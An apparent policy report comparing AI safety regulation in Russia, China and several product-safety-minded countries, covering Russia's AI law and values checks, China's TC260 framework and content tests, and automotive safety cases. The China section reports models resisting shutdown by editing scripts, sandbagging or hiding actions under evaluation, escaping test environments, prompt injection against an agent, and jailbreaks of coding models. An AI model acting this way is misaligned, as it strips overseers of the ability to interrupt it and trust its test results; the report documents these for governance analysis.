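The Ministry of Digital Development began with a broad bill on regulating the use of AI, but by May 2026 the government had softened it after businesses objected. The May draft let developers train on any available data and had three categories of model: sovereign, national and trusted, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A presidential council on civil legislation had also criticized the original bill, according to the law firm Denuo's update *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

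In June the bill got a new title, "On supporting the development of artificial intelligence technologies in the Russian Federation". The state broadcaster RT (2026) described the new version as a move from strictly regulating the industry to stimulating it. The bill no longer required labels on AI-generated content. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the government had also left data centres, cross-border models and liability for AI outputs to later rules.

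*The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, compares the first version of the law with the adopted one. The first version covered the whole AI market, while the adopted law concentrates on large foundation models. The adopted law omits the trusted category and the detailed division of liability between developers and others, but includes the values check. A Russian developer who wants a favoured legal status will therefore need official confirmation of a model's values, while "trusted" status would be voluntary under the draft concept of October 2026.

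The legal news agency RAPSI (2026), in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* ("State Duma passes law on sovereign and national AI models"), gives the law's timetable. The government submitted the bill on 25 June, and the State Duma, the lower house, passed it in first reading on 7 July and in second and third readings on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin then signed it, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) confirms, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July. It is Federal Law No. 243-FZ, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

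More changes are likely. On the day of the vote, the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that deputies would have to return to the main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's report (2026). In mid-July, the law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* ("Law on supporting the development of AI technologies", 2026) still listed the original regulatory bill among the laws in preparation, so some of the stricter rules could come back.

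### Which models the law covers

The law defines a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level, learns from data, serves as a basis for other software and handles many different tasks. It must also have at least 1 billion parameters. This threshold is low, since leading models have hundreds of times as many parameters. A contributor to the Russian software site Linux.org.ru (2026) concludes that a model with 1.5 billion parameters may fall under the law, while one with half a billion does not. A Duma committee suggested clarifying the threshold, but deputies left it unchanged.

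A model's size is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, gives two examples in *ИИ закон писан* ("AI has a law written for it", 2026). A bank's system for assessing borrowers and a factory's system for spotting defects are too small and specialised to be covered, although the first can cost people money and the second can let unsafe products through. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for riskier uses, such as screening job applicants.

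Two statuses are at the centre of the law:

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under majority Russian control | The same |
| Developer's role | Carries out every stage of development and can reproduce the whole process, including training | Decides and changes the structure, software and adjustable parameters |
| Foreign components | Chernovol: no foreign software or infrastructure | Allowed under an open licence, including other foundation models |
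| Where the model produces answers and stores data | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Check against Russian law and traditional values | Required | Required |

Majority control means that the Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens without a second citizenship hold more than 50% of the votes. Chernovol adds that developers may train either kind of model on foreign data, which matters for quality.

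The national category probably reflects how few Russian models could qualify as sovereign. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of the country's major AI systems are based on foreign models.

Sovereign or national status brings a model state support, access to government data for training and an exemption from copyright. Under the exemption, developers may train the model without asking rights holders, using works they obtained lawfully or public works that have no technical barrier to access. The government can also reserve particular uses for sovereign and national models, but must agree those in finance with the Bank of Russia. Interfax connects this power to safety in "sensitive" areas such as government information systems, so here officials present domestic control itself as a safety measure.

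The rules take effect in stages:

- 1 September 2026: definitions, general principles and the powers of state bodies.
- 1 March 2027: the two statuses, developers' duties, labelling and the copyright exemption.
- 1 September 2032: the end of an exemption for models already in use on 1 March 2027 in areas that the government reserves. Until then, organisations can keep using them, provided that they process and store the data in Russia.

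A ministry that installs a foreign open model in early 2027 could therefore keep it for more than five years. That is a long time if officials really consider such models dangerous, but replacing working systems overnight would also be risky.

### Values, labels and dangerous capabilities

Both kinds of model must receive confirmation that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists those values, which include patriotism, a strong family, mercy, collectivism, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The Linux.org.ru contributor calls the moral-values requirement perhaps the law's most unusual provision, because it requires a set of numbers to conform to moral values.

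The government still has to decide how the check will work. Chernovol, writing after the law was adopted, points out that no criteria existed yet and nobody knew which officials would apply them. Developers could not tell in advance whether a model would pass, and Chernovol warns that such wide discretion creates a risk of corruption.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, defended the requirement as a way to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critically important fields. He also told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) that the law would protect against deepfakes.

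The labelling rules do little about deepfakes. Model owners must make it possible to embed a warning in generated audio, video and images, and platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people add one when they post. Users decide whether to label their content. (Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reported that the law requires labels, but RAPSI and the law firms agree that they are voluntary.) The Duma rejected an amendment from Communist deputies that would have made labels compulsory. Fraudsters have no reason to label fake voices, and a compulsory rule wouldn't have changed that.

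On dangerous capabilities, the law has only general duties. According to Firm.One, developers of sovereign and national models must:

- take organisational and technical measures to keep the model safe or secure (the word is again *bezopasnost*);
- set rules for using, updating and retiring the model;
- keep technical documents detailed enough for someone to assess the safety of using it.

These duties could support serious testing if later rules specify it. For example, the rules for retiring a model might include a way to shut it down. But none of the detailed accounts by RAPSI, Firm.One, Pepeliaev Group, sl.legal and Chernovol mentions a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, deceive its operators or resist correction. Developers without either status don't have these duties, and the law creates no new penalties.

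The law's definitions touch on loss of control without treating it as a danger. In the text that the Moskva news agency (2026) published, AI can include the ability to improve its own functions independently, and a large foundation model works towards goals set by a person. People who study loss of control would ask what happens when the model's behaviour diverges from those goals. The law also allows special rules for defence, state security and policing, so safeguards for some of the most dangerous uses may appear in separate acts.

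### Measuring conformity with SLAVA

Before the law passed, researchers had built a benchmark to measure a model's political answers, called SLAVA (Socio-political Landscape And Value Analysis). ISP RAS developed questions for it with RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains many Russian officials, and included it among the institute's tools in May 2026. The government has not named SLAVA as the official test, but the benchmark shows what such a test could look like.

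Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov describe about 14,000 tasks on history, social studies, political science and geography in a Russian and post-Soviet context. The questions come from databases for the Unified State Exam (the Russian school-leaving exam), open exam questions from leading Russian universities, and specialists at the two institutions. Experts from several disciplines then checked the tasks. The developers are quite open that the correct answers reflect official sources, which they describe as close to the position of the Russian Federation.

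Each question has one of three levels of provocativeness, depending on how sensitive the topic is for the person or model answering. A question about the status of Crimea, for example, would presumably get a high level.

The levels help distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from disagreement with the official answers. Suppose each level has the same number of questions and two models both score 80% overall. One scores 80% at every level, so it probably has ordinary gaps. The other scores 95% at the two lower levels and 50% at the highest. It can evidently answer questions on these subjects, but it departs from the official answer, or declines to answer, when the topic is politically sensitive.

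One weakness of a single set of questions is that a model may have been trained on them and their answers. GRACE-LLM, a larger test system from the same two institutions, may help. Its GenA module generates new tests in ten languages. Its TrustVar module rewords questions in more than ten ways while trying to keep their meaning. If a model answers the original correctly but fails the reworded versions, it may have memorised the answer. GRACE-LLM can run SLAVA and other tests on more than 50 models, and it calculates more than 30 measures. Some compare an answer with a reference answer, and others use another language model to judge it.

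Both techniques are harder to use on politics than on arithmetic. Replacing "special military operation" with "war" might preserve the meaning for a linguist, but in Russia the choice between those terms is political, so a model may reasonably answer the two versions differently. If the judge is a language model developed abroad, its scoring could reintroduce the foreign bias that officials worry about.

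SLAVA also probably measures agreement with approved answers more than it measures values. A model can learn the official account of the Second World War without becoming more merciful or patriotic, just as a pupil can pass the exam without believing the textbook. Foreign developers could presumably train a model to score well too. Such agreement may still be all that an official inspector needs.

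### Why dependence and bias are real problems

The worry about dependence on foreign AI is reasonable. In the summer of 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, as the Gaidar Institute noted in the same July review that carried Chernovol's article. An organisation that relied on either model for its daily work would have had to find a replacement quickly. Russia, which is under heavy sanctions, has more reason than most countries to expect such restrictions. A foreign service also receives whatever its users type, which could include medical records or government drafts.

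Russian data centres and open licences solve part of the problem. A foreign supplier can't easily switch off a model once a Russian company has a copy on its own servers, and users' data can stay in the country. But Russian ownership and hosting won't remove a backdoor that a national model has inherited from a foreign one. Even a sovereign model could acquire a backdoor, since the law allows foreign training data.

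Foreign bias is also a reasonable concern. A model picks up assumptions from its training text, much of which is in English, and then from the people whose preferences developers use to train its answers. A Russian pupil who asks about the Eastern Front may get an account that reflects what those people find important or acceptable. The pupil is unlikely to notice, especially when the answer is in fluent Russian.

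Sergei Glazyev, the state secretary of the Union State of Russia and Belarus, made this argument when he announced a joint AI system. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* reports that he described young people as vulnerable to manipulation by foreign models, particularly American and Chinese ones. He said the two countries would develop a trustworthy "sovereign" system that would provide objective information. He also said tests had shown a prominent Western chatbot glorifying fascism, but he didn't name the chatbot or give evidence. The charge is at least plausible, since xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025.

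Glazyev didn't explain what he meant by traditional values. If the problem with foreign models is that their developers' values colour their answers, a model deliberately built around two governments' values has the same problem. It may suit those governments better without being objective.

### Safety and political control

Critics object that the values requirement puts political control under the heading of safety. For example, a chatbot that gave the official account of the war in Ukraine could pass a values check even if it recommended a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, while one that gave the correct dose but called the war an invasion could fail. Only the first is likely to injure anyone. A regulator that reported a single safety verdict would hide this difference from hospitals and patients.

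There is some evidence that Russian models already avoid politics. The Moscow Times, which the Russian authorities have banned as "undesirable", cites a Ghent University study of 14 leading models. YandexGPT and GigaChat, the largest Russian ones, censored political topics the most, even more than Chinese models, which operate under their own content rules. They often replied that they couldn't discuss a topic or suggested that users look elsewhere. The study predates the law, so the new check can't have caused this. The developers were probably already being careful, and a check with unclear criteria will give them more reason to be.

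Refusing to answer might not even improve a model's score on SLAVA, since exams normally mark a refusal as wrong. To score well, the developer would have to train the model to give the approved answer. Users would then get more replies, but would find it harder to see that politics had shaped those replies.

*Sovereign Intelligence*, published by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, goes further, arguing that Russia is using the law to turn AI into a propaganda weapon. The publisher has an obvious stake in the war. The law mostly offers incentives instead of dictating answers, and seeking sovereign or national status is voluntary. A deputy prime minister said in June 2026 that Russia would not ban foreign AI, according to a headline from the state agency Sputnik (2026).

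However, a developer without either status could lose government customers and would have no special copyright exemption for training. A Russian company that wants to build a large model may therefore find it hard to skip the values check, even though the check is formally voluntary.

The ownership and data storage requirements don't depend on the values check. The government could use those requirements and security tests alone to protect ministries from a foreign supplier's decisions, and leave a model's account of history to its developers and users. If it keeps the check, it could at least publish the criteria, report the result separately from any security assessment, and let developers appeal. The procedure it adopts before March 2027 will show how far officials intend to use the check to control what models can say.

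## Safety and security as one programme in China

In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China, and three state bodies issued warnings about it. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged security risks in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and that the agent could misread what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (a play on the claw in the name), which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, WeChat users forwarded one newspaper report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

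A British or American official would probably treat hacking, unreliable AI systems and propaganda as separate problems. Chinese officials can call them all *anquan* problems, because the word means both safety and security. One regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes many of the rules on them. It was policing political content online years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

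TC260, the committee that writes technical standards under the CAC, puts all these harms in one document. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers invented answers, poisoned training data, illegal output, automated cyberattacks and models that resist being switched off. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software. Russian officials have the same worry, but Russia responded by creating a separate legal status for domestic models.

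### The framework from version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024.

| Version | Released | Main change | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Lists risks within AI systems and in their use | A possibility for the future |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Covers the whole life cycle and adds knock-on effects, such as those on jobs | One of the guiding principles |
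| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Treats agents and robots separately | Partly a fault that some models already show |

In version 1.0, TC260 put loss of control near the end of the list, among the ethical risks. It wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people.

The Carnegie Endowment found that Version 2.0 dealt with catastrophic risks in more depth, and suggested reading it as a preview of future standards and possibly regulations. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, Jiang (2025) described the main change as a move from keeping a static list of risks to managing a system throughout its life.

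In version 3.0 TC260 put misbehaviour by models on the same list as hallucinations and malicious prompts. A model pursuing a task may, it warns, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and edited or disabled the shutdown script.
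- Some noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 doesn't name the models or their developers, so readers can't check these cases from the document. It concludes that such behaviour makes a system harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust. The preface also mentions recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

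The new version also covers open models, an awkward subject for China because its developers release so many. TC260 admits that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. Chinese developers have promoted open models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

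None of the three versions is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates let the CAC keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. Wen Yuheng, an AI law specialist at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise a company. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") reprinted the interview.

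Courts might eventually use it in a similar way. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion by the Supreme People's Court under which providers of generative software are liable only if they were at fault. A company that had ignored published guidance could find it harder to show it had taken reasonable care.

### Content rules and the tests behind them

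The rules on what a chatbot may say are much stricter. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Among other things, they ban output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages national unity, promotes terrorism or spreads obscenity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content, a step that remains voluntary in Russia.

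TC260 set numerical requirements for these duties in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard. An annex lists 31 risks, of which eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised uses such as medicine.

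A provider has to prepare three sets of questions:

| Questions | Minimum in the set | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In samples of 300 questions each, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted set covers China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics. Evasive replies like those researchers found in Russian chatbots would be a problem here. The general test checks whether the model's answers are acceptable.

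Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must also check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. This probably excludes some material that most people would want excluded, such as instructions for fraud, along with political writing that would be legal in many other countries.

The 2024 document also tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. It sets no pass mark for any of these risks, although it does specify how many political questions a model must refuse.

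Framework 3.0 calls for companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official from a CAC technical centre, conceded in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("Framework 3.0 focuses on these aspects") that compliance testing still had gaps. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and checks on the strength of models' guardrails. These are basic security problems, and Wang's admission is more credible because he was speaking for the regulator's side.

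### How urgent is loss of control?

On 24 November 2025 the state think tank CAICT published a 58-page report with a scheme for ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, since they are likely but relatively mild. Loss of control of artificial general intelligence gets medium-to-low priority. CAICT considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and it considers the technology immature.

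This is a reasonable way to divide inspectors' time, since a ministry can act on leaking chatbots this year. But the maturity criterion is a questionable guide to research. If the dangerous technology is immature, the remedies probably are too, and researchers may need many years to develop them. Low likelihood alone isn't a reason to give a risk low priority either, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a million people has the same expected toll as certain harm to a thousand. CAICT partly accepts this, since it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

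CAICT's published tests followed its priorities. According to AI Safety in China, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards. These are serious findings about misuse, not loss of control, and CAICT published them although all three developers are Chinese.

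CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, included an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", as ChinAI points out, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations. In February 2026 CAICT widened the benchmark again. Version 2.0 has a category for frontier safety, which covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. Companies register for these assessments, according to ChinAI, so a developer that expects a bad result may stay away.

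The CAC sounded more concerned by September 2026. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and TC260 released version 3.0 four days later. Events between the CAICT and TC260 documents may explain some of the difference between them. CAICT ranked loss of control low because it seemed unlikely in the near term, whereas TC260 could cite reports of models disabling shutdown scripts and breaking out of tests. A model that edits a script is far from unstoppable, so an official could accept every example in the box and still rank loss of control low, as CAICT did.

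Other parts of the state have different concerns. In an essay that same month, the minister of state security listed six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). When American AI leaders proposed slowing down, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. If they are right, it makes sense to issue warnings and build quickly at the same time.

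Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the central government suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Scholars from his institute and from China University of Political Science and Law have also addressed extreme risks in their proposals for a national AI law. China's legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but had not published an official draft when Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* was published.

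### Who does the work

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory links research to standards. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, and made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information technology. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

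WG9's likely priorities for 2026 are more immediate and include agent safety, guardrails, personal data and AI that imitates human companions. TC260's 90-page report on agents has a similar emphasis. It identifies 11 threats, most of them operational, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But its recommended measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against loss of control.

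The laboratory's own tests combine the different meanings of *anquan*. Its SALAD-Bench includes questions about biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, while FLAMES tests ordinary harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. With two partners, the laboratory also built PACEbench, which tests whether models can attack realistic networks with several computers and working defences. In 2025, none of the seven models tested could get past those defences. That result no longer reflects what AI can do, given the real break-ins that TC260 describes in version 3.0.

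The China AI Safety and Development Association represents Chinese institutions internationally. Leading institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network". This name is more accurate because the association brings together existing organisations, whereas the British institute is a government body with its own testers. The Carnegie Endowment saw its creation as an important sign that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

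Concordia AI is smaller and independent of the state, and much of what English speakers know about this field comes from its reports. It organises safety forums with Chinese institutions and advises on policy. Its staff follow the Chinese documents closely, but they have an interest in showing that China takes frontier risks seriously, which may bias its counts.

Most of the research groups are at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong has worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one's answers. This work is relevant to loss of control because people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A Tsinghua University group has attacked models with doctored images, and researchers at Tianjin University have tested whether models seek power or cooperate with other AI systems.

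### Counting papers and monitoring models

Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted technical papers on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship. It found an average of nearly 15 a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Concordia also identified 11 leading groups, each with at least one researcher listed among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Alignment was the most common subject, and few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally.

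Concordia counted 57 papers for April 2026 in its July 2026 edition, up from about 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is almost four times the early 2024 average, though the exact multiple means little because single months can be unusual, such as those just before a conference deadline.

A larger problem is that the 2024 count excluded safety research on small models. A researcher who had always studied adversarial attacks would enter the count only after switching from a small image classifier to a large language model, so some of the growth may come from existing researchers changing subjects. The count also gives equal weight to a paper on making a chatbot refuse requests and one on whether a model would resist correction.

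Concordia also tests models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025. The platform runs benchmarks on leading models from several countries, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some benchmarks measure whether a model has abilities that could do damage, and others measure whether it behaves safely, for example by refusing a dangerous request or answering honestly under pressure. The platform combines both kinds of results into a risk index, on which a very capable model with weak safeguards scores worst.

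Concordia found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One possible explanation is that developers improve fastest at what they can easily specify. They can collect thousands of requests for malware or nerve agents and train a model to refuse them. Chinese developers have had plenty of practice at this because of the content rules. They have no comparable list for loss of control, because the harmful behaviour may appear during an ordinary task.

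In August Concordia reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. An index of this kind can rise even as safeguards improve. As a simplified example, suppose an index multiplies a model's dangerous capability, on a scale of 100, by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model with a capability of 20 that fails to refuse half of them scores 10. A later model with a capability of 80 that fails to refuse 30% scores 24, more than twice as high despite its better safeguards.

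The August results came from version 2.0 of the platform, launched in July, so combining them with the first-quarter results in a single trend would be unwise. Benchmarks also have the weakness TC260 describes, that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. This affects scores for loss of control more than scores for chemical knowledge, because a model that withholds knowledge looks less capable, while one that suppresses harmful behaviour during a test looks safe.

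### Political control or frontier safety?

One view is that the Chinese programme is mostly political control with some fashionable language about catastrophe. The content tests support this view, because a chatbot that misses their pass marks can be kept off the market, while the parts of the framework about deception and shutdown are only advice. CAICT itself wrote that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, whereas foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that even the benchmark the authorities began building in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

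The opposing view is that China is making a serious effort on frontier safety that foreigners overlook. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence for something close to this, including President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence and wants an international agreement, and its memo is a selection of encouraging statements. Leaders' speeches are also weak evidence of what inspectors do.

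The technical work is better evidence, because a government that cared only about censorship would have little reason to test whether coding models write malware, or to have its standards committee describe how models cheat on evaluations. Companies have also done more than the content rules require. In early February 2026, 13 of them signed commitments on agent safety. Concordia's briefings that autumn covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on cyberattacks in Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

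Chinese AI safety research goes beyond political control, but enforcement is still largely about political control. In two years, loss of control has gone from a remote possibility to a named fault, and a research community now works on it. Yet a Chinese developer still faces much firmer consequences for a chatbot that criticises the Party than for one that deceives its evaluators. Officials may not have decided how far to go. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said they had put AI safety up for discussion without making up their minds about it.

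If Chinese regulators did want binding frontier rules, they could build on an existing procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already registers public chatbots and expects test results from their developers, so it could also require a test for deception or resistance to shutdown, though that test would be harder to design. Testers can use a sample of 300 questions to check whether a model refuses to discuss a banned subject. To check whether it will accept being switched off, they have to give it a long task, real tools and a reason to keep going, without letting it detect that they are watching.

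## Safety as product reliability in France, Germany, Japan and South Korea

Many of the engineers who work on AI safety in France, Germany, Japan and South Korea come from industries such as cars, aircraft and factory equipment, and they focus mainly on accidents and faults. A braking system doesn't recognise a test and behave better during it, so these engineers can usually trust test results. Their industries have used such results for decades to decide whether a product is fit to sell.

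Researchers who see safety as product reliability regard AI as a new kind of component that has to meet the same standard as other components. The developer specifies the conditions of use, looks for ways the product could fail, tests it and documents the results. An assessor then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### How engineers show that a pedestrian detector is safe

Some cars brake automatically when their camera detects a pedestrian ahead. Engineers first write down where such a system is supposed to work, for example on country roads in daylight. Then they list the hazards. The car might fail to brake for a person, or it might brake hard for a shadow and be hit from behind.

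Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D. A hazard that could kill, arises in everyday driving and leaves the driver almost no chance to react gets a D, the strictest level. If any one rating is a step milder, the level drops to C. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software, but doesn't set a permitted software failure rate.

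ISO 26262 deals with broken hardware and mistakes in design or programming. A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when nothing has broken, perhaps because its training images included little rain. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings and foreseeable misuse, and requires a numerical target for each hazard.

"Detect pedestrians" is too vague to be a target, so engineers have to decide how far away the person may be, how much of the body a parked car may hide, and whether someone on a bicycle counts. They might then require the detector to find 95% of pedestrians with a confidence score above 70%, with the misses spread evenly across situations. The even spread matters because a detector could find 95% of pedestrians overall and still miss every wheelchair user.

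When one sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, the car may have other sensors that detect them. If the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 20, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only one in 400. If the same conditions cause both sensors to fail, they could together miss as many as one in 20, so engineers need to know why each sensor fails as well as how often.

Tests alone can rarely prove that failures are rare enough. Suppose the target is at most one miss in 10,000 encounters. If that were the true rate, the probability of no misses in *n* encounters would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So the engineers would need about 30,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident of meeting the target. These encounters would also have to be independent and typical of real roads, so 30 video frames of the same person wouldn't count as 30 encounters.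 After retraining the network, the engineers might have to start again.

They therefore combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failures | Share of pedestrians missed at each distance | Too few tests to cover every situation |
| Known weaknesses | Results on images with added rain, blur or noise | Covers only the problems somebody thought of |
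| Precautions during development | Checks that the training data include all the specified conditions | Hard to tell how many failures they prevent |
| Protection on the road | A monitor that notices unfamiliar images and hands control to the driver | The monitor can also fail |

In one analysis, engineers plotted each pedestrian's height in the image against how well the network had detected that person. The network generally detected taller figures more easily, but it detected a few of them poorly, and some of those were riding bicycles. This gave the engineers a specific weakness to investigate, which an average score would have hidden.

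The final product is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. It starts with a broad claim, breaks it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence that an assessor can challenge. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency brake. Its method requires 34 items of documentation, even though SMIRK is a demonstration system that runs in a simulator and only assists a driver on country roads. Documentation can't determine how much remaining risk society should accept, and that question is still open for automated driving.

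### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

This method is already hard to apply to machine learning, even in narrow products. Yutaka Oiwa, who leads work on AI quality at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), explains in *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems* that engineers normally assign a countermeasure to each risk and test each one separately. With a trained model, adding data to address one risk may not remove it, and may undo an earlier fix for another. For instance, training a detector on more examples of cyclists could make it worse at recognising people with pushchairs.

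A general-purpose language model causes trouble at the first step because nobody can list all its uses. According to AIST's *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025) ("Generative AI quality management guideline"), the developer of an ordinary machine-learning model knows what the model is for and can set quality targets accordingly. By contrast, the developer of a foundation model doesn't know its final uses, and the company that builds a service on it has no part in the original training. Users can also type almost anything, so engineers can't specify in advance exactly which inputs will cause problems.

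AIST's solution is to assess the finished system instead of the model. A language model has no fixed purpose, but a hospital's appointment assistant does, so its developers can say what would count as a failure. In slides on the guideline, AIST (2025) gives three main messages: the use determines the quality target, developers should build in quality outside the model, and they should choose models whose makers disclose suitable information. A developer might filter the model's inputs and outputs, connect it to a reliable database, and have a person check its plans before it acts.

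The French defence and electronics company Thales takes much the same view. *Trustworthy AI* (Genet, Roger and Engel, 2026) describes an AI system as a model combined with "a given operational purpose", and says its developers should look after it from design to maintenance.

This advice is sensible for most companies, because they can't change the model they use. But it leaves flaws in the model itself for someone else to fix. If a popular model has a dangerous flaw, thousands of companies may each build their own protection against it, and some will do it badly. AIST acknowledges that these companies generally can't require the model's developer to practice quality management.

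AI agents make the purpose vague again because the user supplies a goal and the system chooses the steps. AIST says developers must ensure that an agent plans as expected, but they can't list every plan beforehand.

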